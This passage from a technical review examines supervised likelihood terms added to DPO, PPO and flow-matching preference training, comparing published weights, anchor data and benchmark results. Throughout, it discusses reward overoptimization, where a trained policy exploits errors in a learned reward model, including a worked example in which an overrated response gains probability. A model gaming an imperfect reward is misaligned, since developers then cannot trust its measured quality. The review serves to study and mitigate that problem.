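2. Express the weight as λ/β. Starting shares between 0.5% and 30%, in steps of about a factor of three, cover nearly all the published values. For 300-token responses, this range corresponds to token-averaged weights of 0.0075 to 0.45 when β is 0.01, and 0.075 to 4.5 when β is 0.1.
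3. Hold λ/β constant while changing β, and then adjust λ at the best β.
4. Judge each setting at its own best checkpoint, on prompts that are not part of the final benchmark.

The metric used to choose the weight in the last step matters. Yuan and colleagues chose 0.03 by its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 and then reported that same score, which slightly inflates the result for the chosen weight. Liu and colleagues' appendix says they selected η by comparing "validation loss" on the test split of their training data, but it isn't clear whether this loss included the supervised term. If it did, the comparison favored small weights, because the term adds more to the loss as η grows. In the Gemma run, the chosen responses had summed log-probabilities of about −400, so at β = 0.05 the supervised term adds 0.1 to the loss when η is 0.005 and 1.0 when η is 0.05, compared with a DPO loss that starts at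 0.69.

With extra gradient computations, a developer could also measure ρ on a sample of pairs before training, as Jian and colleagues did during training for a small model. To stop a pair's own first step from lowering the likelihood of its chosen response, λ/β must be at least (ρ − 1)/2. If ρ is 1.05 for a typical pair, λ/β should be at least 0.025. This calculation ignores the effect that pairs have on one another, and ρ changes during training, so the result is only a starting point for the search.

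#### Signs of too little weight

The simplest way to check whether the supervised term has an effect is to compare the likelihood of the chosen responses with that in a plain DPO run. If the curves match, the run is in effect plain DPO. Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with every combination of three β values and four supervised weights. Where the term barely changed the likelihood of the chosen responses, it barely changed output quality either.

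Likelihood often falls somewhat as a model improves, so a fall alone does not show that the weight is too low. Shi and colleagues propose two further measurements, both on the ten most probable next tokens at each point in the model's output. The first is the entropy of those tokens' probabilities, which is high when the ten are about equally likely.

With DPO and IPO, entropy rose early in training while the chosen responses lost probability. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that tokens from preferred answers were still more probable than the others, but by a shrinking margin. Entropy later began to fall, which they interpret as those tokens becoming less probable than other candidates, to which the model now gave too much probability. Win rates often began to decline at the same point.

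The second measurement is the total probability of the ten tokens. Under the hinge loss, the entropy never reversed direction, but this total shrank, so the model sampled unlikely tokens more often. A visible symptom is an output that switches to another language partway through.

Either sign is a reason to raise λ or to stop training earlier. Shi and colleagues call the two signs strong predictors, but they infer this from the shape of training curves and do not report how often a turn in entropy would have been a false alarm. They acknowledge that the measurements also depend on the task, since a request for a random number should produce a flat distribution.

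#### Signs of too much weight

If the supervised loss dominates, training resembles plain supervised fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on chosen solutions alone, the rejected solutions also gained probability and ended up with probabilities close to those of the chosen ones. With the combined loss at a weight of 1, the chosen solutions gained probability, the rejected ones lost it, and the gap kept growing. The supervised term's weight is too high if the rejected responses gain probability along with the chosen ones and the gap stops growing.

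The outputs can also become too uniform. In Shi and colleagues' runs, models that assigned higher likelihood to the preferred responses used fewer distinct word sequences across their answers to different prompts. The same models recalled facts better on two question-answering datasets, so a developer who tracks only such a benchmark would keep raising the weight. Win rates were usually highest at an intermediate likelihood. A search over the weight can find that peak only if the grid extends far enough in both directions for win rates to fall.

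## Which responses to imitate

Developers usually compute the supervised term on the chosen responses, since the DPO loss already needs their log-probabilities. The worst-case derivation also allows other responses, because the log Z terms cancel for any baseline. Liu and colleagues require only that the preference data cover the baseline responses, and they mention samples from the initial model as an alternative.

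The theorem guarantees that the exact maximin policy does about as well as the baseline or better, because the baseline's own coverage coefficient is zero. This holds even if annotators never compared the baseline's responses, provided that the reference policy can produce those responses and the theorem's other assumptions hold. Any stronger guarantee depends on coverage. If the data contain no comparisons involving the baseline's responses, the coefficient can be infinite for every other policy, which leaves only the guarantee relative to the baseline.

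The bound also includes the KL divergence between the baseline and the reference policy, divided by √N, so the floor is looser when the baseline is far from the reference. This term is zero for samples from the reference policy. For the stronger model in the earlier example, whose 300-token responses have a divergence of 90, it loosens the floor by 0.37 reward points when N is 60,000.

### The quality ceiling

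The supervised loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the anchor data, so a large λ pulls the policy's average quality toward that of the anchor responses, whether that raises or lowers it. A chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so if both are mediocre, the term rewards the model for imitating a mediocre response.

A simplified example shows roughly how large this ceiling is. Suppose both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference policy, their true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the average reward of several kinds of anchor response, relative to the reference policy's average, and the KL divergence of a policy that imitated them perfectly.

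| Anchor data | Average reward above the reference policy | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the reference policy | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen responses, Bradley-Terry labels | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Chosen responses, error-free labels | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Best of 4 by true reward | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Best of 16 by true reward | 1.77 | 1.84 |

The usual KL-regularized objective has a target with a higher average reward than the chosen responses. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) raises its average by 1/β points, or one point when β is 1. Perfect imitation of the chosen responses would lose almost two-thirds of that gain. At the weights developers have published, the supervised likelihood term's gradient is at most a few percent as large as the preference loss's at the start of training, so the term lowers the target only slightly unless training continues long after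 the model has learned most pairs.

In Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback runs, DPO improved the gold reward over the reference policy by much more than supervised learning on the chosen responses alone did. They did not combine the two losses, so the results indicate only what to expect when λ is very large.

### Alternatives to the chosen response

Samples from the reference policy make the supervised term a second KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point but does not itself improve it. This requires generating one response per prompt, which the developer can store before training, and processing a third response in each step. If annotators compared two samples from the reference policy, the chosen and rejected responses together already form such a sample, but the term then raises the likelihood of the rejected response as strongly as that of the chosen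 one. Support for this choice comes from theory and from small synthetic problems, such as those on which Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version of VPO.

Best-of-n samples raise the quality that imitation can reach, but they require n generations and n reward-model scores per prompt. They also bring the reward model's errors into the anchor data. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the unseen response c with probability 0.1. If the reward model wrongly scores c highest, c is the best of two samples 19% of the time and the best of 16 about 81% of the time. A supervised term on these samples would push the policy toward the response the term is supposed to guard against. The risk is smaller if a different reward model or people select the samples.

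Tajwar and colleagues tested imitation of best-of-n samples in a toy problem where each response was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and training used the exact reward. Imitation alone did worse than IPO, which also lowers the likelihood of rejected responses. With an added term that lowered their likelihood, imitation matched IPO. In a version with one-token responses, imitation beat IPO when the reference policy already favored the best answers. Because the reward was exact, the experiment tests how efficiently imitation changes a policy but not how well it works when the reward is wrong.

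Even when the developer repeatedly draws best-of-n samples from the current policy, each batch becomes outdated as the policy trains on it. In a task that rewarded short answers, Tajwar and colleagues found that two gradient steps per batch worked better than one, but many steps hurt. They attribute the harm to the log-likelihood loss, which keeps pulling the policy toward the older version that generated the samples. When the loss is used as a regularizer, some of that pull is intended.

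Demonstrations by people or by a stronger model can be better than anything the reference policy usually produces, and SLiC-HF allows imitating them. However, someone has to write or pay for them, and the preference data usually contain no comparisons with them. Without such comparisons, the reward model in the worst-case objective, which is optimistic about the baseline, can score the demonstrations as high as its class allows. The protection therefore depends on the developer being right that the demonstrations are good.

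Imitating verified correct answers does not cap a model's quality on tasks where answers are either right or wrong, since no response can beat a correct one. A model that solves 56% of problems needs about 1.8 samples on average to produce a correct solution, and one that solves 5% needs 20. The check usually covers only the final answer, so the model may also be trained to imitate faulty reasoning that reached a correct result. Iterative RPO and the offline test of VPO both used verified correct answers as the responses to imitate.

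Imitating verified responses can still damage other abilities. Qian, An and colleagues (2025), in *AAPA*, fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on instruction-following responses that had passed a program's checks. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score rose from 56.6 to 60.0, but its average over twelve benchmarks fell from 40.8 to 38.5. The 4-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score rose from 80.1 to 80.6, while its average fell from 62.5 to 60.8. These runs used the supervised loss alone, without a preference loss or a small weight to limit the supervised loss's effect.

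Finally, imitating pretraining text preserves general knowledge and language skills, but the text contains no information about which responses people prefer. Liu and colleagues describe the loss on such text as imitation like their own, but on different data. One could fit this loss into the worst-case derivation by treating a document's opening as the prompt and the rest as the baseline response. The floor would then apply to how well the model continues documents, and the preference data would contain almost no information about those prompts.

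### Noisy, long and unfamiliar chosen responses

If a label is wrong with probability q, independently of the responses, the 0.56-point advantage of the chosen responses in the example is multiplied by 1 − 2q. At q = 0.25 the advantage is 0.28, and at q = 0.5 the chosen responses are samples from the reference policy. Noise therefore weakens this kind of anchor without making it worse than the starting model. But if the pairs came from other models, random labels would make the anchor data as good as the average of those models, which may be below the reference.

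Rashidinejad and Tian consider poor responses that look good by chance, as well as good ones that look bad by chance. When a poor response is chosen, a supervised term on chosen responses makes the problem worse, because it keeps raising that response's probability after the preference gradient has faded. Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER, which combines a weighted form of entropy with a worst-case reward objective and can provably compete with the best policy that the data cover. A simpler precaution is to compute the supervised term only on pairs where annotators agree or the scores are far apart. The derivation permits this because the baseline need not include every chosen response.

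Averaging the anchor loss over tokens keeps long responses from dominating it, but doesn't stop the model from learning to write long ones. Tajwar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that preference labels usually favor much longer responses, so chosen responses tend to be longer than the reference policy's own. A length-controlled evaluation can show whether a gain from the supervised term is due only to length.

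When another model wrote the chosen responses, the policy may assign low probability to many of their tokens. The supervised loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens, so it mostly changes the policy where the other model's habits or knowledge differ from its own. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive supervised fine-tuning as a special case of learning an implicit reward. They find that its KL term becomes constant during optimization, so nothing in the loss limits how far the model moves. They lowered the learning rate to compensate and report relative gains of up to 25% on instruction-following tasks.

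Unfamiliar anchor responses are also not easy to learn from. Tajwar and colleagues built a dataset in which shorter responses were always better and 95% of the responses were cut to lengths that the reference policy seldom produces. DPO moved the model toward these rare but very good responses much more effectively than supervised learning on the chosen responses did.

### Pretraining gradients in InstructGPT

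Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model trains on the policy's own samples. Each update raises the log-probability of responses that the reward model scores above average and lowers it for the rest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, also limits how far each batch can move the policy. Tajwar and colleagues class this kind of training as offline even though the responses are new, because the scores come from a model fitted to the old comparisons. New samples do not correct the reward model's errors unless someone labels them, so the case for pessimism still holds.

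In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, in this way. PPO lowered the model's scores on public benchmarks for reading comprehension, translation and everyday reasoning. To limit the loss they added pretraining text to the objective, which became

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E_pretraining[log π(text)]

InstructGPT's PPO-ptx training used eight pretraining examples for each response the policy generated, and multiplied the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8. This number is not comparable with the λ values for DPO, because it depends on the scale of PPO's gradients and on how the code averages the text loss.

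Mixing in pretraining text reduced the performance losses on all the tracked benchmarks without making human raters like the model's answers less. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation. Raising the KL coefficient worked less well, since it lowered reward much more and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores. These benchmarks measure forgetting, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining text also kept the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

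### Demonstrations in recent policy-gradient methods

Recent hybrids mostly add demonstrations to help a model solve problems it fails on its own. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a correct solution that the policy never samples, and a demonstration supplies one. SRFT (Fu et al., 2025) and CHORD (Zhang, Xie et al., 2025) add a supervised loss to the reinforcement learning objective, and CHORD adjusts the weight of that loss during training. Yan et al. (2025) instead mix outside solutions into the policy's samples. These methods are meant to improve accuracy and training efficiency on tasks with checkable answers, not to guard against an unreliable reward model.

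Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) aim to counter reward overoptimization by training the policy to match the reward that human demonstrations receive, rather than to maximize reward. A response that scores far above the demonstrations is as much of an error as one that scores far below. This removes the incentive to search for inflated scores and explicitly limits the policy to the quality of the demonstrations.

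Qian and colleagues cite reward exploitation as one motive, but their main experiments measure accuracy and closeness to a teacher model. They store one response per prompt from Qwen3-235B. During training, a fixed discriminator network compares each new response with the stored one and scores it between −1 and 1. The discriminator is a modified version of POLAR, a reward model that judges whether two responses are likely to come from the same policy. They add a loss based on this score to supervised fine-tuning, to CHORD, and to GRPO, which ranks several responses to a prompt against one another. In the main experiments, the reward is 1 if a response passes a program's check and 0 otherwise.

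The table gives their scores on instruction following and the average over twelve benchmarks, two of which test instruction following.

| Training | Instruction following, 0.6B | Average, 0.6B | Instruction following, 4B | Average, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.62 | 40.81 | 80.10 | 62.52 |
| GRPO | 74.09 | 40.93 | 86.90 | 68.11 |
| CHORD | 73.52 | 41.19 | 86.97 | 69.30 |
| GRPO + discriminator | 79.58 | 41.99 | 88.17 | 68.39 |
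| Supervised, then GRPO | 77.40 | 42.56 | 89.75 | 65.75 |
| Supervised, then GRPO + discriminator | 79.57 | 43.61 | 90.45 | 68.11 |

The most direct evidence on supervised terms comes from comparing GRPO with CHORD, which adds joint supervised training. The addition left instruction following almost unchanged and raised the average by 0.3 and 1.2 points for the two models. The smaller model's coding score fell from 32.6 to 17.6 with GRPO alone, but only to 26.1 with CHORD. As in InstructGPT, the supervised loss mainly protected abilities that the reward did not measure.

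The discriminator improved instruction following in every pairing, but by less than the advertised gains of 5.77 and 3.75 points. Those gains are for a two-stage run with the discriminator in both stages, compared with GRPO without supervised pre-training. Compared with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, the gains are 2.46 and 0.90 points.

Rewarding resemblance to the teacher can hurt instruction following. In an ablation, adding the discriminator's raw score to the pass/fail reward lowered instruction following from 76.25 to 68.47, while using a transformed score as a separate loss raised it to 78.94. The teacher's responses do not always pass the checks, so a policy rewarded for resembling them may give up some correctness. Qian and colleagues recommend a weight between 0.0001 and 0.01 and acknowledge that a weak teacher or a poorly calibrated discriminator would reduce the benefit.

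They also found that the discriminator brought the distribution of response lengths closer to the teacher's than GRPO did. This is evidence of less drift, but a policy can stay close to a teacher's style and still exploit a faulty check. Testing for exploitation would require a separate judge of true quality, like the one Gao and colleagues used.

### Whether the worst-case derivation still applies

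Qian and colleagues use "adversarially" in their paper's title, but their method keeps the discriminator fixed, so nothing searches for the reward that makes the policy look worst. The discriminator is also a learned proxy that the policy could exploit. The extra loss doesn't include the likelihood of the teacher's responses, so it is not the supervised term that the derivation produces.

Adding a true supervised loss to PPO does not satisfy the derivation either. A supervised step changes DPO's implied reward along with the policy, but it leaves a separate reward model as it was. If that model's scores are r̂, the policy that maximizes

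E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · E_base[log π(y₀ | x)]

gives every response outside the anchor data a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β), whatever λ is. The anchor responses gain probability, and all the others shrink by the same factor, whether the reward model overrates them or not.

The earlier three-response example, with β = 1, shows the difference. The reward model scores a, b and c at 1, 0 and 2, although c's true reward is 0. The anchor data contain only a.

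| Training | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model, λ = 0 | 50.7% | 18.7% | 30.6% | 0.60 |
| Fixed reward model, λ = 0.1 | 55.2% | 16.9% | 27.8% | 0.64 |
| Fixed reward model, λ = 1 | 78.6% | 8.1% | 13.3% | 0.83 |
| Worst-case reward model, λ = 0.1 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 0.82 |

With a fixed reward model, λ has to be ten times larger to get about the same true reward as the worst-case solution. Unlike the DPO loss, a separate reward model gives two points every time the policy answers c, and the supervised term has to outweigh that reward. A smaller β makes this harder. At β = 0.1, keeping answer a at 50% takes a λ of about 0.42, over a hundred times the value in Pang and colleagues' DPO runs.

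When a program checks the answers, there are no preference comparisons and no set of plausible reward models to choose the worst from. If the check is accurate, the reward is known and pessimism is unnecessary, though demonstrations can still help the policy find correct answers. If the check has loopholes, a worst-case argument would need data that limit how wrong the check can be.

A developer can instead build pessimism into a separate reward model by applying the worst-case penalty to it. The model is trained to fit the comparisons while scoring the policy's samples lower and the baseline's higher. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes a related approach and claims to reduce reward exploitation. It trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy that is optimized for high ones. That policy is obtained by rejection sampling, which keeps or discards candidate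 responses according to their scores. The paper notes that earlier methods with provable robustness relied on DPO, and it examines whether a policy can safely maximize a pessimistic reward without any KL penalty.

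## Measured effects on chat quality and overoptimization

Most direct tests of DPO with and without a supervised term measure chat quality by having a strong language model judge which of two answers is better. DPO with the term usually scores slightly higher, but the gain is no larger than the variation in plain DPO scores between research groups. To show that the term reduces overoptimization, a study would need to track true quality as the policy moves away from its starting point, using a measure that training does not optimize.

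### The first comparison

Liu and colleagues tested the term on two families of models with about 7 billion parameters, following the published recipes for the Zephyr chat models. One family starts from Mistral-7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and trains for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The other starts from Gemma-7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, and trains for two epochs on a small mixture of public preference datasets. In each family they trained one model with DPO and one with DPO plus the supervised loss on chosen responses, keeping the other settings the same and using a single random seed.

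GPT-4 judged the models on three sets of prompts. For prompts held out from the preference datasets, it picked the better of two answers shown in random order. For MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions, it scored each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10. For the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared each model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline.

| Measure | Mistral, start | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DPO + term | Gemma, start | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, DPO + term |
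|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, win rate over starting model | – | 77.3% | 79.0% | – | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 5.088 | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.266 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 4.69% | 17.27% | 21.01% | 4.61% | 13.69% | 13.85% |

The model with the term does better in every row. When GPT-4 compared the two trained models directly on held-out prompts, the model with the term won 56% of the time in the Mistral family and 54% in the Gemma family, counting each tie as half a win.

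These direct comparisons are small. Liu and colleagues began with 200 prompts per family and kept 150 after discarding what they call undesired annotations from GPT-4. If the two models were equally good, chance would typically move a win rate on 150 prompts by about 4 points. The Mistral result is 1.5 times that distance from 50%, and the Gemma result is 1.0 times. Pooling the two families gives 55% on 300 prompts, which is suggestive but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Detecting a true win rate of 55% four times out of five would take nearly 800 prompts.

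As a rough cross-check, the Bradley-Terry model can be applied to the win rates over the starting models. It implies that the model trained with the supervised likelihood term should beat the DPO model about 52% of the time for Mistral and 55% for Gemma. All four figures are consistent with a true advantage of a few percentage points.

Gemma gained 0.15 points on AlpacaEval, or about one prompt in 805. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 3.7 points but its length-controlled rate rose by only 2.1, so longer answers probably account for part of the gain. The MT-Bench gaps are 0.10 and 0.23. If the two models' scores on the same question typically differ by 2 points, the sampling error in the average gap is about 0.16, so neither gap is clearly distinguishable from noise.

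In an appendix, Liu and colleagues add a direct comparison on each benchmark, using the model family that had the smaller gap there. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model with the term had a 57.8% win rate against DPO, which is two standard errors above 50% and their strongest result on chat. On AlpacaEval, the Gemma model with the term had a 52.0% win rate, or 51.3% after controlling for length.

Training adds uncertainty beyond the sampling error on prompts, because a second run with a different seed would give a different model. The plain DPO scores show how large the differences between runs can be. The officially released Zephyr model, also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, has a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 13.2%, compared with 21.2% for the DPO model that Liu and colleagues trained. With nearly the same recipe, Yuan and colleagues report 22.6% for DPO, and Zhang and colleagues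 report 20.5% in their work on SELM. Even without the released model, these DPO scores span 2.1 points, as much as the gain from the supervised term. The table's many rows do not reduce this uncertainty, because they all describe the same two pairs of training runs.

A separate experiment with the Gemma model tested maths, science questions and coding, without worked examples or chain-of-thought prompting. It used a different codebase and a supervised loss averaged over tokens.

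| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | DPO + term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The 4.6-point gain on GSM8K is more than twice its sampling error, so it is better supported than any of the chat results. It is also puzzling, because in common units this run has the weakest supervised term of all the published settings. At the start of training, that term pulls on the chosen response with about 0.3% of the preference loss's strength. The released Gemma-based Zephyr model, trained with plain DPO, scored 47.3% on the same test, so about two points of the gain again fall within the range of plain DPO runs.

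Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence that the term alleviates overoptimization, citing the higher log-probability of chosen responses during training. They treat the fall in this log-probability under DPO as a consequence of overoptimization, but they didn't measure whether quality fell too. They judged only the final models, and their DPO models beat their starting models by wide margins. The results therefore don't show that DPO had passed its peak quality, the point after which a remedy for overoptimization would be needed.

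### A sweep of weights on Llama-3-8B

Yuan and colleagues used DPO with a supervised term as a baseline for HyPO, their method of clipping the reference model's margin. They started every run from the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint and trained on UltraFeedback. Of the five supervised weights they tried, 0.03 gave the best result.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Agreement rate |
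|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO + supervised term, weight 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO, clipping alone | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The supervised term barely changed the agreement rate, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. This is expected if the term raises the likelihood of both responses in many pairs.

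The raw win rate did not change, while the length-controlled rate rose by 1.8 points. This suggests that the term made answers somewhat shorter, whereas the Mistral results of Liu and colleagues suggest that it made them longer. The length-controlled gain was about two points in both experiments.

Picking the best of five weights by AlpacaEval score could by itself produce most of this gain. If none of the weights had any real effect and each run's score varied randomly around DPO's true score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (roughly the sampling error at this win rate), the best of the five would beat DPO's true score by 1.7 points on average. Correlation between scores on the same prompts would make this selection effect smaller, while differences between training runs would make it larger.

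Other changes to DPO brought larger gains from the same starting model. SimPO reached 30.7%. Trust-region DPO (Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) reached 31.8% by updating the reference policy during training so that it stays close to the model. Yuan and colleagues say such updates help mitigate overoptimization. They chose the learning rate and β by validation loss for the methods they trained themselves. The supervised term scored lower despite the advantage of being tuned on the benchmark.

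The smaller comparisons by Cho and colleagues and Im and colleagues, described earlier, don't change this picture.

### Likelihood and quality in Command R

Shi and colleagues studied how the likelihood of chosen responses relates to output quality across many runs, which gives a better view of training than comparing final models. They trained two of Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private set of more than 100,000 pairs covering multilingual conversation, code, tool use and safety. They tried six values of the main hyperparameter for each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss.

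A closed-source reward model scored the quality of the trained model's answer and a competitor's answer to each of 433 prompts. This reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. The "win probability" is σ(r_v − r_c), where r_v is the trained model's score and r_c is the competitor's. Unlike a count of wins, this measure distinguishes narrow wins from clear ones. The competitors included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models.

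Win probability peaked at an intermediate likelihood of the chosen responses. A quadratic curve fitted the points better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model. This removed over 40% of the variance left unexplained by the line, so the better fit is unlikely to come only from the quadratic's extra flexibility. Win probability was also not highest where the chosen responses were most likely and the rejected ones least likely.

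However, the curve may largely reflect how far training has gone, so it does not show that raising the likelihood with a supervised term would lower quality. Each run contributes a point every 500 steps. A barely trained model typically has a high likelihood for the chosen responses and modest quality, and an overtrained DPO model has a low likelihood and reduced quality. For DPO and IPO, the worst losses came after about 1,000 steps, halfway through one epoch at their batch size of 32. Their learning rates were also 10 to 20 times higher than those of Liu and colleagues, which probably explains why they saw quality fall within an epoch.

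In the grid of β values and supervised weights described earlier, the supervised term changed quality little where it barely changed the likelihood. Shi and colleagues ran a similar grid with IPO, and another with DPO on the 35B model and the private data. In the 35B runs, models with similar likelihoods tended to follow the same course in win probability and output diversity, whatever their supervised weight.

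Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for the KL penalty, which changed how far a policy moved but not its gold score at a given distance. If the supervised term works the same way, it slows the fall in likelihood, and stopping earlier could have much the same effect. Shi and colleagues describe the term as a way to regulate likelihood that is still susceptible to overoptimization, since pushing likelihood too high can also hurt performance.

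Models with a higher likelihood scored better on factual recall, but the metric was word overlap with a reference answer, which favors short answers. When asked where Dakar is, one model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while another gave a correct full sentence and scored 8.7%. When GPT-4o judged correctness instead, all the models scored higher and the trend remained, so brevity does not explain the whole effect.

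### Gold reward against distance from the reference

Like the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, this study uses a fixed reward model as judge, but it differs in two ways. The judge did not label the training pairs, so a fall in its score could reflect a mismatch between the judge and the labels as well as overoptimization. The horizontal axis is the likelihood of responses in the dataset, which does not measure how far the model's own outputs have moved. A model can put much more probability on responses outside the data while the likelihood of the chosen responses barely changes.

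Liu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues do not plot gold reward against KL divergence with and without the supervised term. Their win rates are therefore indirect evidence about overoptimization, and we can learn little about it from the final model's win rate alone.

Suppose true quality follows the curve d(1 − 0.1d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Quality then peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. The table shows three ways the supervised term could affect a DPO run.

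| Case | DPO ends at | Quality | With the term, ends at | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO goes past the peak and the term slows it | d = 8 | 1.6 | d = 6 | 2.4 |
| DPO stops before the peak and the term slows it | d = 4 | 2.4 | d = 3 | 2.1 |
| The term improves the curve itself, to d(1 − 0.08d) | d = 8 | 1.6 | d = 8 | 2.9 |

In the first case, the term helps, but stopping DPO at d = 5 would have done better than either run. In the second, the term hurts, although it works exactly as it does in the first. The term makes moving a given distance safer only in the third case. Comparing two final models cannot distinguish the first case from the third.

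The worst-case theory predicts the third case. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrated the unseen response c, the pessimistic policy had an average true reward of 0.82 at a KL divergence of 0.12. Without pessimism, no strength of KL penalty raised the average above 0.676. If the theory describes what happens in language models, the gold-reward curve should be higher with the term than without it at the same distance. If the term only slows training, the two curves should coincide.

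Existing methods are enough to test this. A developer could label pairs with a gold reward model, train with several supervised weights, and save checkpoints throughout. At each checkpoint, they could estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The DPO curves that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2024, which plot GPT-4 win rates against KL divergence, could serve as the baseline. Pipano and colleagues trained for four epochs and tracked the chosen responses' log-ratios across checkpoints, but they compared SquaredPO only with DPO.

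For text, the most direct evidence that the likelihood term limits a measured decline is the test of pessimistic VPO on ARC-Challenge, described earlier. But Cen and colleagues plotted accuracy against training steps, so even this result does not show whether VPO and DPO differ when they are equally far from the reference model.

### An image-generation test

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, measured the quality that training optimized and several other qualities that it did not. They used flow-matching models, which generate an image by moving random noise step by step along a learned path. The probability of an image is hard to compute with these models, so a method called FlowDPO replaces the negative log-probability in the DPO loss with the model's squared prediction error. The corresponding supervised term is the same squared error,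 computed only on preferred images.

The first test was a toy problem in which the truth is known. The training data lie on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two preferred bumps and one dispreferred dip. A good sample has to lie both in a preferred region and on the surface. With β = 1, FlowDPO put 92% of its samples in the preferred regions, but none of them were on the surface. Adding the supervised loss kept 91.7% in the preferred regions and made 82.9% of all samples good. Supervised training alone made 83.4% good, so the preference loss did not increase the share of good samples at this setting.

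A KL divergence penalty kept 87.4% of the samples on the surface, but only 45.7% were good. The toy problem also included χPO, which Huang and colleagues proposed as a stronger alternative to the KL penalty. At β = 1 it failed as FlowDPO did, with 92.7% of samples in the preferred regions and none on the surface. Larger values of β kept both methods on the surface but left fewer than half of their samples in the preferred regions, so changing β did not solve the problem as the supervised loss did.

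The main experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, on pairs selected for how accurately the image reproduces requested text. The held-out scores were GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, and HPSv3 and UniReward, two learned models of overall quality. The last column averages the relative changes in these three scores.

| Training | Text accuracy (optimized) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward | Average change, held-out scores |
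|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 | – |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 | −17.6% |
| FlowDPO + supervised loss | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 | +2.0% |
| FlowDPO + KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 | −0.3% |
| Supervised loss alone | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 | +9.0% |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 | +5.5% |

With FlowDPO, the optimized score rose while all three held-out scores fell, the typical pattern of overoptimization. Adding the supervised loss reversed the fall and raised text accuracy further. These results are stronger evidence than the chat results because the differences are many times larger and appear on several measures.

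Han and colleagues call supervised training on preferred images, without a preference loss, a strong baseline. It gave the best held-out scores of any method but improved text accuracy much less. Combining the supervised and preference losses achieved most of the gain in text accuracy but lost most of the gain in held-out scores. Their own method, ThermoDPO, also relies on a supervised anchor. It combines the two losses through a smooth maximum, so the larger one dominates the update, whereas the usual combination adds them with a fixed weight.

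Several details weaken the result. The table uses a guidance scale of 4.5, which sets how strongly the sampler follows the prompt. When both models were sampled at a scale of 2.0, FlowDPO scored higher than the starting model on HPSv3 and UniReward and lower only on GenEval (0.49 versus 0.53). The damage therefore depends partly on the guidance scale. Han and colleagues also report that images from FlowDPO with the supervised loss still look noticeably degraded, although their automatic scores are slightly above the starting model's. The human evaluation used only 30 prompts and compared ThermoDPO with each of the other methods, so it does not compare FlowDPO with and without the supervised loss.

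The mechanism by which a supervised loss helps FlowDPO may not carry over to text either. Lowering a rejected response's probability in a language model moves that probability to other responses, because the total is always one. FlowDPO's squared errors have no such constraint, so it can reduce its loss by making predictions on rejected images worse, which can damage the whole generation process. A supervised loss counteracts this by favoring accurate predictions, whether or not the reward is flawed.

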